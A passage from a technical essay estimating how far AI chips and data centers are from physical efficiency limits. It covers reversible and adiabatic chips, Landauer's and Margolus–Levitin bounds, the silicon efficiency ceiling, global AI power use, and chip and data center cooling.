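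One of the most detailed recent measurements comes from the University of Edinburgh. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 16 artificial neurons that sorts 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white images of arrows into four directions. The team had ten chips made and tested five, which classified more than 95 percent of the images correctly. They measured energy use by powering a series of classifications from a charged capacitor and recording how far its voltage fell. The chips used between 2.1 and 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design did in simulation.

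The chip ran at one megahertz, about a thousandth the speed of a typical processor. The measurement covered only the part that multiplies and adds. The comparators that set each neuron's output ran on an ordinary power supply. The logic is not reversible, since many images produce the same output, but the chip can still recover energy because the inputs stay in place until the charge has flowed back.

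Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded in 2021 and Frank joined in 2024, has combined energy recovery with reversible logic. Its first test chip, Ice River, has a resonator on the same piece of silicon as the logic. Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that simulations run before the chip arrived suggested it would recycle 50 percent of its energy. Earley told Clarke that the company had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple. In May 2025, Fortune reported Vaire's claim that early tests pointed to a halving of electricity use for many computations (Kahn, 2025). Nobody had independently verified the claim.

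The results from the finished chip were lower. In a test that August, it used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives more detailed figures from the company for a chip running at 500 megahertz. A conventional driver would have used 1.77 times as much energy to charge a bank of capacitors and 1.41 times as much to run an adder, so the chip saved 44 percent on the capacitors but only 29 percent on actual logic.

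DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because using many slow chips is expensive. No independent laboratory appears to have published measurements of Ice River. As of September 2026, the articles on Vaire's website included no results from a second chip. The company had planned a commercially competitive product for 2027 or 2028. Von Hippel cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones, far above the factor of 1.41.

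Other groups have published designs for newer manufacturing processes. *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026) reports that individual 16-nanometer gates used up to 3.83 times less energy than conventional CMOS, apparently in simulation.

### How well neural networks suit the method

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights and adds up the products. Adding a number to a running total is reversible, because subtracting the same number undoes it. A machine that keeps the inputs and weights can therefore compute each product, add it to the total, and run the multiplication backward to clear its scratch space. Most networks then apply a many-to-one function, such as replacing negative totals with zero, but the machine can stay reversible by writing the result to a new location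 and keeping the old total.

Such a network would have to erase very little. With 100 layers of 10,000 units, each connected to every unit in the layer before, one pass takes roughly 10 billion multiplications and leaves about two million totals and outputs. Bennett's method could clear these by running the whole network backward, which would double the work. Simply erasing them would mean erasing one number per 5,000 multiplications, which already avoids nearly all the erasures of conventional arithmetic. This resembles the semi-reversible matrix method, where the number of operations also grows much faster than the number of results.

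Training has a similar structure. Standard training already stores many of the intermediate results, because it needs them to work out how to adjust the weights. It also processes many examples between adjustments. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each weight takes part in about three multiplications per token during training. With a million tokens per adjustment, each weight takes part in about three million multiplications before it changes once, so erasing the number added to it would hardly matter.

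AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, and rounding after each addition destroys information, so subtracting the number just added no longer restores the old total exactly. A reversible version would need exact arithmetic with wider registers, and could then round once at the end of each sum.

The slower speed is a more serious drawback. AI computations suit large numbers of slow chips because many processors can work on them at once, which is why Quanta Magazine calls AI the most promising application. *High-Performance Low-Power Adiabatic Systolic Array Design in Advanced FinFET Nodes* (2026) applies adiabatic logic to a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units that multiplies matrices. But a network's layers have to run in order, and a language model usually has to finish each token of its answer before starting the next. Extra chips can share the work within a layer but cannot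 remove this sequence. A service that has to answer users in seconds can therefore tolerate less slowing than a training run or an overnight batch of queries.

### What still costs heat

The power supply has been the main practical obstacle. The *SRC CSR white paper* calls energy loss in the clock and supply the commercial "deal-killer" of earlier designs. DeBenedictis explains that a reversible chip needs about as much power flowing into its circuits as a conventional one, but saves energy by recovering most of it, so the inductors have to handle the full flow in every cycle. A resonator with a quality factor (Q) of 100 loses about 6 percent of its energy per cycle, while one with a Q of 10 loses nearly half, however efficient the logic is. The clock generator in the systolic array design is more than 60 percent efficient at one gigahertz, so it loses up to 40 percent of the power.

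DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors that store energy in the motion of charge carriers and take up much less room than ordinary coils. One layer of them could power a chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvins and uses at most 165 milliwatts. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers. The inductors also have to stay cold, and moving one joule of heat from 4 kelvins into a warm room takes at least 74 joules of work. This would cancel much of the saving for any chip that could otherwise run warm. Superconductors that work at 77 kelvins reduce this minimum to about 3 joules.

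Transistors also leak current even when they are not switching. A slower circuit leaks for longer during each operation, so the total heat per operation is af + L/f, where f is the clock frequency, af is the loss to resistance, and L is the leakage power. The total is smallest at f = √(L/a), where the two terms are equal. Suppose that at one gigahertz a circuit loses 100 units of energy per operation to resistance and 1 to leakage. Its best speed is 100 megahertz, where it loses 10 units to each. The total falls from 101 units to 20, only about a fivefold reduction, and slowing the circuit further makes it less efficient. *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* reports such an optimum for every gate tested.

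A machine with limited memory also has to erase old inputs and answers to make room for new ones. Erasing each bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy if no other copy remains. The total energy depends on how much data goes in and out rather than the number of steps, and a calculation can take trillions of steps on a small amount of data.

Correcting errors also erases bits. Suppose one operation in 10¹⁵ goes wrong and fixing each error erases about 50 bits. Landauer's limit would still apply, but the machine could carry out some 2 × 10¹³ operations for the minimum heat of erasing one bit.

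### The price of erasing

Landauer's limit therefore applies only to computing that erases information. DeBenedictis writes that reversible gates have no fundamental lower bound on heat. Norton says every step must create entropy, which would set such a bound, though gates driven by the same power-clock might be able to share that entropy.

P1 still holds in a different form, because the Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast a given amount of energy can drive ordinary digital logic, and a finite mass can hold only a limited number of devices. At a fixed power, the ideal total rate √(PN/a) depends on the hardware as much as on the electricity. Using the argument to cap an AI system's computing therefore requires a limit on its supply of chips as well as energy, and kT ln 2 alone is not enough to calculate the cap.

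Reversible computing would not help an AI system if its hardware is fixed. Conventional chips lose ½CV² of energy each time they charge a circuit, whatever program they run, so rewriting the system's software using Bennett's method would double its work without reducing that loss. To benefit, the system would need new chips, and probably far more of them.

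## How far present chips and data centers are from the limits

Reversible chips are still experimental. The chips that run AI today erase bits at nearly every step, so Landauer's limit applies to them in full. Measuring how far they are from the limit first requires converting it from energy per erased bit to energy per floating-point operation.

### From erased bits to operations

At 300 kelvins, one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought estimates that a chip erases about ten bits per operation in 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation loses eight bits by turning two 8-bit numbers into one, and Forethought adds a couple for the intermediate steps. Dividing by ten gives a limit of about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. In February 2025, Forethought put the chips of the time at roughly 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

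Ten erasures is optimistic for ordinary logic. The standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates, each with one output, and 56 small adders, each with two. The next multiplication overwrites all 176 output bits. The 16 input bits determine all of these bits, but a chip that erases correlated bits separately must release heat for each. Adding the product to a running total overwrites more. A count between 100 and 1,000 is therefore more realistic for conventional designs, which lowers the limit to between 3.5 × 10¹⁸ and 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J. A machine that kept its inputs, like the reversible neural network described earlier, could need well under ten erasures.

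Rubin, which NVIDIA recently began shipping, is one of the most efficient AI chips of 2026. NVIDIA rates it at 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second. This is a "dense" figure, which counts only operations the chip performs. "Sparse" figures, often twice as high, also count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives the power as roughly 1.8 kilowatts per chip, based on guidance from before the launch. Rubin's efficiency is then about 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Landauer's limit is 3.6 million times higher if each operation erases ten bits, 360,000 times higher at 100 bits, and 36,000 times higher at 1,000.

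The gap is still about 6.5 orders of magnitude, nearly two years after Forethought's estimate. Chips have improved since then, but the estimate's figure of 10¹³ operations per joule was generous for 8-bit work in early 2025. NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 according to the research group Epoch AI, performs about 2.8 × 10¹² dense 8-bit operations per joule.

Whole data centers are a little less efficient than single chips because servers and networks also need power. In NVIDIA's specification, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips performs 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

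Much of the recent progress has come from using numbers with fewer bits. Rubin is 3.4 times as efficient as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it reaches about 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J, only 1.6 times the H100's figure, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) already listed a Meta chip at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J in 16-bit arithmetic. Reducing the number of bits cannot go on for long, because Rubin also has a 4-bit mode, and 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

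### A ceiling for conventional silicon

Landauer's limit leaves out most of the heat a real chip produces. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient CMOS, the technology in nearly all present chips, could become. They assumed digital logic that stores values as electric charge, loses most of the stored energy at each switch, and keeps memory separate from the processor. That excludes adiabatic circuits, analog and optical devices, and materials such as carbon nanotubes. They also assumed a temperature of about 300 kelvins and used 4-bit numbers to get an optimistic bound.

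They treated three sources of heat separately, starting with the switching of transistors. A transistor needs an energy barrier to hold its state, and thermal noise would constantly flip a bit behind a barrier of only kT ln 2. Earlier estimates of the least energy per switch ran from about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Ho and colleagues widened the range to 10⁻¹⁸, so their cheapest switch costs about ten times Landauer's limit and their dearest about 350 times. (The paper gives kT ln 2 at 300 kelvins as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is actually kT. The slip does not affect the result, because the range for a switch comes from other work.)

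The number of switches per operation is harder to estimate. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically one in ten of them switches at each clock tick, so the minimum is about 30 switches. But a processor also needs circuits that control the arithmetic. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes per tick. A 16-bit multiplier alone might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip served such operations, the overhead would be a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues therefore allowed a range of 30 to 3,000 switches. Combined with the energy per switch, this range would give an efficiency between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J if switching were the only energy loss.

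The second source is the wires between transistors, which the chip has to charge and discharge. The energy per operation is

C × L × N × V²,

where C is the capacitance per meter of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage.

Capacitance has hardly changed since 2007, at about 2 picofarads per centimeter. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals, and spreading wires out makes signals travel farther. Better insulators could reduce capacitance by a factor of about four at most. Ho and colleagues still allowed for a tenfold improvement. They estimated that the H100 has about 240 nanometers of wire per charged transistor, and considered lengths from 190 nanometers down to 12.5. The upper value is based on an industry roadmap for 2037, and the lower one assumes transistors close to the smallest that silicon's crystal structure permits.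 They assumed one wire per switch, so N also ranges from 30 to 3,000.

Voltage matters most because the energy used in switching a transistor is proportional to the square of the voltage. Present chips use about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor could work at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. The range chosen for the estimate was 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

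For wires alone, the paper gives a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J. The upper end looks like a misprint, because multiplying the most favorable values gives 1.3 × 10¹⁹, and the paper later uses roughly 10¹⁹.

The third source is leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is idle. One older design was reported to leak 10 nanoamperes per transistor, which would waste 520 watts in a chip with 80 billion transistors. FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, reduce this to about a hundredth of a watt. Industry forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to dominate by the end of that decade, and FinFETs are a large part of the reason it does not. Ho and colleagues left leakage out of their final model because it would matter only if switching and wires were both at the most favorable end of their ranges.

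They then drew random values from all the ranges and added the losses from switching and wires. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, they divided it by 16, because a multiplier's size grows with the square of the length of its numbers. The result, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, is 207 times the H100's efficiency. They read this as a 50 percent chance that conventional chips will stop improving after another 207-fold gain.

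That probability is only as good as the ranges, which rest on judgment as much as on measurement. But the same method gives a comparison for 2026:

| Format | Silicon ceiling, FLOP/J | Gap for the H100 | Gap for Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207 times | 130 times |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 415 times | 120 times |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | no 4-bit mode | 240 times |

Conventional silicon is still about a factor of 100 below its efficiency limit. The gap is widest for 4-bit numbers because halving the length of the numbers should, in theory, quadruple efficiency, but Rubin's 4-bit mode is only twice as fast as its 8-bit mode.

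Ho and colleagues also examined how the energy ceiling affects costs. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it at full power for five years used about $3,000 of electricity, so buyers care more about the chip's price than its efficiency. If chips became far cheaper and electricity did not, the energy ceiling would limit how much computing a given budget could buy.

### Why moving data dominates

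In the chips that Ho and colleagues surveyed, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules. Sending one bit across the chip uses 0.6 picojoules, and reading one bit from the separate memory chips uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore uses about 80 picojoules, as much energy as 530 operations.

Shrinking transistors made this imbalance worse. The energy a transistor uses falls with the square of its width, while the capacitance of a centimeter of wire stays about the same. Chips also contain more wire than they used to, now several kilometers. Magen and colleagues found in 2004 that wires already accounted for about half of the power used in switching, and Ho and colleagues think the share has probably grown since.

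Moving a bit along a wire does not erase it, so Landauer's limit sets no minimum for the heat this produces. The heat comes from charging the wire abruptly. Charging the short stretch of wire that goes with one transistor, about 240 nanometers, to 0.7 volts takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, more than 8,000 times the minimum for erasing a bit.

Designers respond by using each number they read from memory many times. Rubin can read 19.2 trillion bytes per second from memory, so at full speed it performs about 910 8-bit operations for every 8-bit number it reads. For Amazon's Trainium3, the figures in AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) give a ratio of about 510. Training suits such chips because it applies the same weights to many tokens at once. When a language model writes one answer for one user, the chip uses each weight for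 only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Reading the memory still takes power, about 770 watts at Rubin's full rate if each bit takes 5 picojoules.

The efficiencies in chip makers' specifications are therefore peaks, and many programs fall well short of them. The silicon ceiling is also optimistic, because Ho and colleagues counted only the wires in and around the arithmetic units. But their definition excludes chips that compute inside the memory, which would avoid some of the traffic between memory and processor.

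### One data center at three efficiencies

The AI company Anthropic uses Amazon's AI chips at a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the campus's IT power, the capacity available to computing equipment, excluding cooling, at 1,037 megawatts. Its Trainium2 chips could together perform 1.62 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, equivalent to 818,000 H100s. Dividing that rate by the IT power gives 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

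Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first in early November. Its newer count puts Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts. These power estimates are based on satellite images, permits and chip counts, and they are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

With the same 1,037 megawatts, better hardware could do much more:

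| Hardware | 8-bit FLOP/J | FLOP/s | Multiple of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed now | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Rubin, at NVIDIA's figures for a whole site | 7 × 10¹² | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 4.5 |
| Silicon ceiling | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 750 |
| Landauer's limit, ten erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 22 million |

The last two rows assume that all the power goes into arithmetic, although in practice much of it goes elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that the computing equipment at a site like this draws 1.74 times as much power as the AI chips alone, because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. If that extra equipment kept using the same energy per operation, even AI chips that used no energy would raise the site's output by a factor of only 2.35. Reaching the silicon ceiling for a whole building therefore requires making the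 other equipment more efficient too.

The New Carlisle data center has grown mostly by adding buildings. In June 2025 it had 398 megawatts and the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. By October 2026 both figures were about 2.7 times as large, with the same kind of chip. An AI system running there would have had far more hardware after those sixteen months, which the fixed-hardware premise leaves out. Epoch AI expects another 888 megawatts by early 2028, using Trainium3 chips that would be about a third more efficient.

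### Operations per kilogram

The gap in speed per kilogram is far larger. A rack of 72 Rubin chips performs 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. According to the International Energy Agency, a rack in an AI data center can weigh more than a pickup truck, so two metric tons is a reasonable guess. At that weight, the rack performs 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per kilogram. If each operation takes 1,000 logical steps, that is about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps per second per kilogram.

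The Margolus–Levitin bound allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of matter, 33 orders of magnitude more than the rack performs per kilogram. The gap would be 36 orders of magnitude if each floating-point operation counted as a single step, and an error of a factor of two in the rack's weight would barely change it. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰ operations per second, is 22 orders of magnitude above the rack's rate per kilogram.

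Most of this difference exists because nearly all of a rack's mass, like an ordinary laptop's, does no computing. But chips are far from the bound even if we count only the energy they use to compute. Rubin uses about 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit operation. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, that much energy could flip a bit in less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds, while the H100's clock ticks once every 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Chip designers reach limits on power and heat long before this one.

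### The world's AI hardware

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power together, close to the peak demand of New York State. The chips account for about 12 gigawatts, and the rest goes to servers, networks, cooling and losses in power distribution.

Those chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installation takes months, so perhaps only 16 million H100s' worth was already running. The full 20 million could perform 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second, which at 30 gigawatts is 1.3 × 10¹² operations per joule. If each operation erased ten bits at Landauer's limit, the same power would support 10³⁰ operations per second.

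Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The power estimate is harder to update. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, and hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If the world's other AI computing capacity is about as energy-efficient, the total is now about 44 gigawatts. The 46 percent share is uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for it implies a total between 26 and 68 gigawatts.

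Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in chip efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year. A 2.6-fold rise in capacity therefore combines a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency with a 1.9-fold increase in power. In Hutter's terms, AI computing is growing outward, by using more power, faster than it is growing inward, by becoming more efficient. Only the efficiency gains bring it closer to Landauer's limit.

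The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year through software and hardware improvements together. Chips' FLOP per joule improves by only 40 percent a year, which explains a small part of that drop. Most of it must therefore come from software, to which limits on FLOP per joule do not apply. New uses offset much of the savings, because video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

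### What limits growth now

The IEA estimates that data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Our World in Data also cites an Energy Institute figure of 788 terawatt-hours, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Consumption rose by 17 percent in 2025, and by 50 percent at data centers built for AI. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity, and the AI part to triple.

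The two estimates are compatible, even though thirty gigawatts running all year would use 263 terawatt-hours, more than half of the IEA's total for 2025. Thirty gigawatts was the capacity at the end of a year in which computing capacity tripled, some of the chips were not yet installed, and Epoch AI finds that a data center's average draw is typically only 60 to 80 percent of its capacity.

None of the obstacles the IEA lists is a law of physics. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside AI processors, is in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, more than manufacturers can readily fill. Transformers are scarce too. Developers wait for grid connections and permits, some communities oppose new sites, and the investments now exceed what companies can pay for from their own funds.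 Some developers in the United States plan to generate power on site with gas, but the IEA calculates that they would need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than a data center uses, because its demand swings sharply and the supply must not fail.

According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, such bottlenecks limit how fast data centers can expand in the near term. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky is less concerned about electricity, at least in the United States, and argues that companies willing to pay for the chips can probably also pay for the power. Even on the IEA's account, these shortages slow growth but do not set an upper limit on how large data centers can eventually become.

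### The gaps by limit

P4 depends on how long the gaps would take to close as well as how wide they are. The last column of the table shows how many years it would take to reach each efficiency limit at an improvement of 40 percent a year. For silicon, it would take about 14 years, or between 9 and 19 if the ceiling is off by one standard deviation. Getting from there to Landauer's limit would require a different technology, so the longer times assume that one arrives and improves at the same rate. The upper rows use Rubin's 8-bit efficiency of 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J, and the lower ones use the rack's 6 × 10¹⁷ logical steps per second per kilogram.

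| Limit | Value | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Years at 40 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional silicon (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J | 2.1 | 14 |
| Landauer, 1,000 erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J | 4.6 | 31 |
| Landauer, 100 erasures | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J | 5.6 | 38 |
| Landauer, 10 erasures | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J | 6.6 | 45 |
| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ per second per kilogram | 22 | – |
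| Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second per kilogram | 32 | – |
| Margolus–Levitin bound | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second per kilogram | 33 | – |

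## Getting the heat out of chips, buildings and satellites

A limit on operations per joule sets how much heat each operation releases, but not how fast that heat can leave the machine. Heat forms throughout a machine's volume and escapes through its surface. If engineers double the width of a cube packed with chips, it makes eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface, so twice as much heat has to pass through each square centimeter. A dense machine can therefore overheat long before its chips reach any limit on efficiency.

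Engineers call the power passing through each unit of area the heat flux. For a chip that sheds its heat through one face,

operations per second per cm² = heat flux × operations per joule.

NVIDIA's Rubin has two silicon dies of about 800 square millimeters each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). At 1.8 kilowatts, its average heat flux is about 113 watts per square centimeter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the final power rating at 2.3 kilowatts, which raises the flux to about 144 watts per square centimeter. Both flux figures are slightly too high for the silicon because some of the power goes to the memory beside it. A chip ten times as efficient could do ten times as much work on the same area with the same cooling.

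### Switches at maximum density

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, calculated the heat flux from switches packed as tightly as quantum mechanics allows, with each one using the least possible energy. Their switch is an electron in one of two wells, with an energy barrier between them. The least energy per operation is Landauer's limit, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An electron can tunnel through a thin barrier, so wells that are too close together cannot hold a bit. For an electron of mass m and a barrier of energy E, the smallest workable size is about

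ħ/√(2mE) ≈ 1.5 nanometers,

which leaves room for 4.7 × 10¹³ switches per square centimeter. The shortest switching time is about ħ/E, or 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. If every switch flips at that rate, the heat flux is

(4.7 × 10¹³ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹) / (3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 3.7 million watts per square centimeter.

At this barrier height, tunneling would make the switches wrong more than half the time. Higher barriers reduce the errors but use more energy. Zhirnov and colleagues estimate a power density of 5 to 10 million watts per square centimeter, compared with about 6,000 at the surface of the Sun.

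The switching time comes from the same loose reading of the uncertainty principle that Bremermann used. The Margolus–Levitin bound gives a switching time 1.6 times as long for the same energy, which would lower the first figure to about 2.3 million watts, still hundreds of times the flux at the Sun's surface.

No known cooling system could remove so much heat. If N switches share a square centimeter and each flips f times per second, using energy E per flip, then N × f × E cannot exceed the heat flux that cooling can remove. Zhirnov and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,000 watts per square centimeter as the ultimate limit for cooling silicon by convection, in which a moving fluid carries the heat away. At that flux, switches of minimum size and energy could flip about 7 billion times per second instead of 27 trillion. Or designers could keep the full speed and use 1/3,700 as many switches.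 Once cooling is the limit, they can increase density only by reducing speed, and vice versa.

The calculation assumes irreversible logic. *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata* (2006) describes a similar heat problem. Devices one nanometer wide that each lose 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules) 100 billion times per second would give off 160,000 watts per square centimeter. Reversible logic that avoided most of this loss would let designers pack devices far more densely.

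### What cooling can handle

Heat flows from a chip into a coolant in proportion to the difference in their temperatures. Silicon chips stop working reliably somewhere below 400 kelvins, and the coolant usually starts near 300, so the difference cannot be much more than 100 degrees. Better cooling therefore has to move more heat per degree of difference. One method is to etch narrow channels into the back of the chip and pump water through them, which gives the heat a large surface to cross and leaves only a thin layer of silicon between the circuits and the water.

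In 1981 Tuckerman and Pease used such channels to remove 790 watts per square centimeter. *Next-Gen Cooling* (Babar, 2025) reports that a team at Peking University has since removed 3,000, with pumps that used only 0.9 watts per square centimeter. The best result has thus risen less than fourfold in 44 years. *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics* (2026) describes a Korean design that removes more than 2,000 while keeping the chip below 100 °C with room-temperature water. Both newer results exceed the "ultimate" limit of 1,000 that Zhirnov and colleagues cited, so that figure was an engineering estimate and not a law of physics.

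| Source or method | Watts per cm² |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, average | 80–100 |
| Light-bulb filament | about 100 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, average | 113–144 |
| Microchannels, 1981 | 790 |
| Microchannels, Peking University, 2025 | 3,000 |
| Surface of the Sun | about 6,000 |
| One-nanometer devices at 100 gigahertz | 160,000 |
| Switches at maximum density | 5–10 million |

The laboratory record is more than 20 times Rubin's average flux, but parts of a chip have a higher flux than the average. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (Zhou, Zhou and Yue, 2026) reports that local hot spots already exceed 1,000 watts per square centimeter. Heat also shortens a chip's life by cracking joints and moving metal atoms out of the wiring. Each extra degree between 70 and 80 °C lowers reliability by about 5 percent, according to *Multi-Objective Optimization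 and Performance Evaluation of Rhombic Pin-Fin Microchannel Heat Sinks*, which also gives the H100 figure.

Heat already limits how fast some AI chips run. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* estimates that NVIDIA's Rubin CPX is rated at only about 800 watts and will probably run well below its peak speed. But better cooling is getting closer to commercial use. The chipmaker TSMC has cooled a load of more than 3 kilowatts by running liquid directly over the chip, according to Electronics Cooling's *In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (2025).

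Stacking circuits in layers makes heat harder to remove, because each layer adds heat while the area above the stack stays the same. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) defends a design that folds a circuit onto several layers. Folding shortens the wires, which lowers total power at the same performance, and the bottom layer runs only a few degrees warmer than the top. The paper emphasizes the chip's lower power per cubic millimeter. But if folding halves a chip's footprint and the heat leaves through the top, the heat flux there still rises unless total power also falls by half. Designers can reduce the risk of overheating by not placing hot circuits directly above one another.

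### Why not spread the machine out?

Spreading chips apart makes them easier to cool but lengthens the path between them. Light travels 15 centimeters in one tick of the H100's clock, and signals in wires are slower. If one part of a machine has to send a signal to another and receive a reply within one tick, the two can be at most 7.5 centimeters apart.

A cube 15 centimeters wide has 1,350 square centimeters of surface. It could shed about 4 megawatts at the Peking record of 3,000 watts per square centimeter, but less than 200 kilowatts at Rubin's flux. To shed a gigawatt at the record flux, a cube would have to be about 2.4 meters wide, a distance light crosses in 16 ticks.

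A faster clock makes the conflict worse. If designers double the clock rate but still want a signal to cross the machine in one tick, they have to halve the machine's width. This leaves a quarter of the surface area, so the machine can shed only a quarter as much heat. With the same energy per operation, it can perform only a quarter as many operations per second.

Pipes can carry heat out of the interior. Water that flows at one meter per second and warms by 30 degrees carries about 12.5 kilowatts through each square centimeter of a pipe's cross-section. A cube with coolant running through it can therefore shed more heat than its outer faces alone would allow. But the pipes take up room between the chips, and their capacity also depends on their area. *Limits to computation*, a review of what holds back chip scaling, treats energy and physical space as separate kinds of limit, and cooling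 involves both.

AI systems can run on chips that are fairly far apart because much of their work runs in parallel. A signal needs at least a microsecond, or 2,000 ticks of a 2 GHz clock, to cross a site 300 meters wide, but separate buildings can serve separate users. Heat removal therefore limits the total amount of computing much less than it limits how much fast, closely connected computing fits in one place.

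### Cooling a building

Most existing data centers cool their chips with fans. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) says that liquids have up to four times the heat capacity of air, which is true per kilogram. The difference per liter is far larger because water is more than 800 times as dense as air. If 72 Rubin chips draw 2.3 kilowatts each and the coolant warms by ten degrees Celsius, removing their heat takes almost 14 cubic meters of air per second or 4 liters of water per second.

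The usual form of liquid cooling puts a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels inside, on top of each chip. Liquid flows through the block, releases its heat in a heat exchanger and returns. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), NVIDIA's NVL72 rack needs this method because trays with room for air cooling are taller, so fewer would fit. Some operators instead submerge whole circuit boards in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. In the two-phase version, the fluid boils on the hot chip, and the boiling absorbs a lot of heat with almost no pumping.

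Operators measure this overhead as the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. A ratio of 1 would mean no overhead. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* gives a ratio close to 1.01 for two-phase immersion. The ratio can understate an air-cooled site's overhead, because fans inside the servers normally count as computing equipment.

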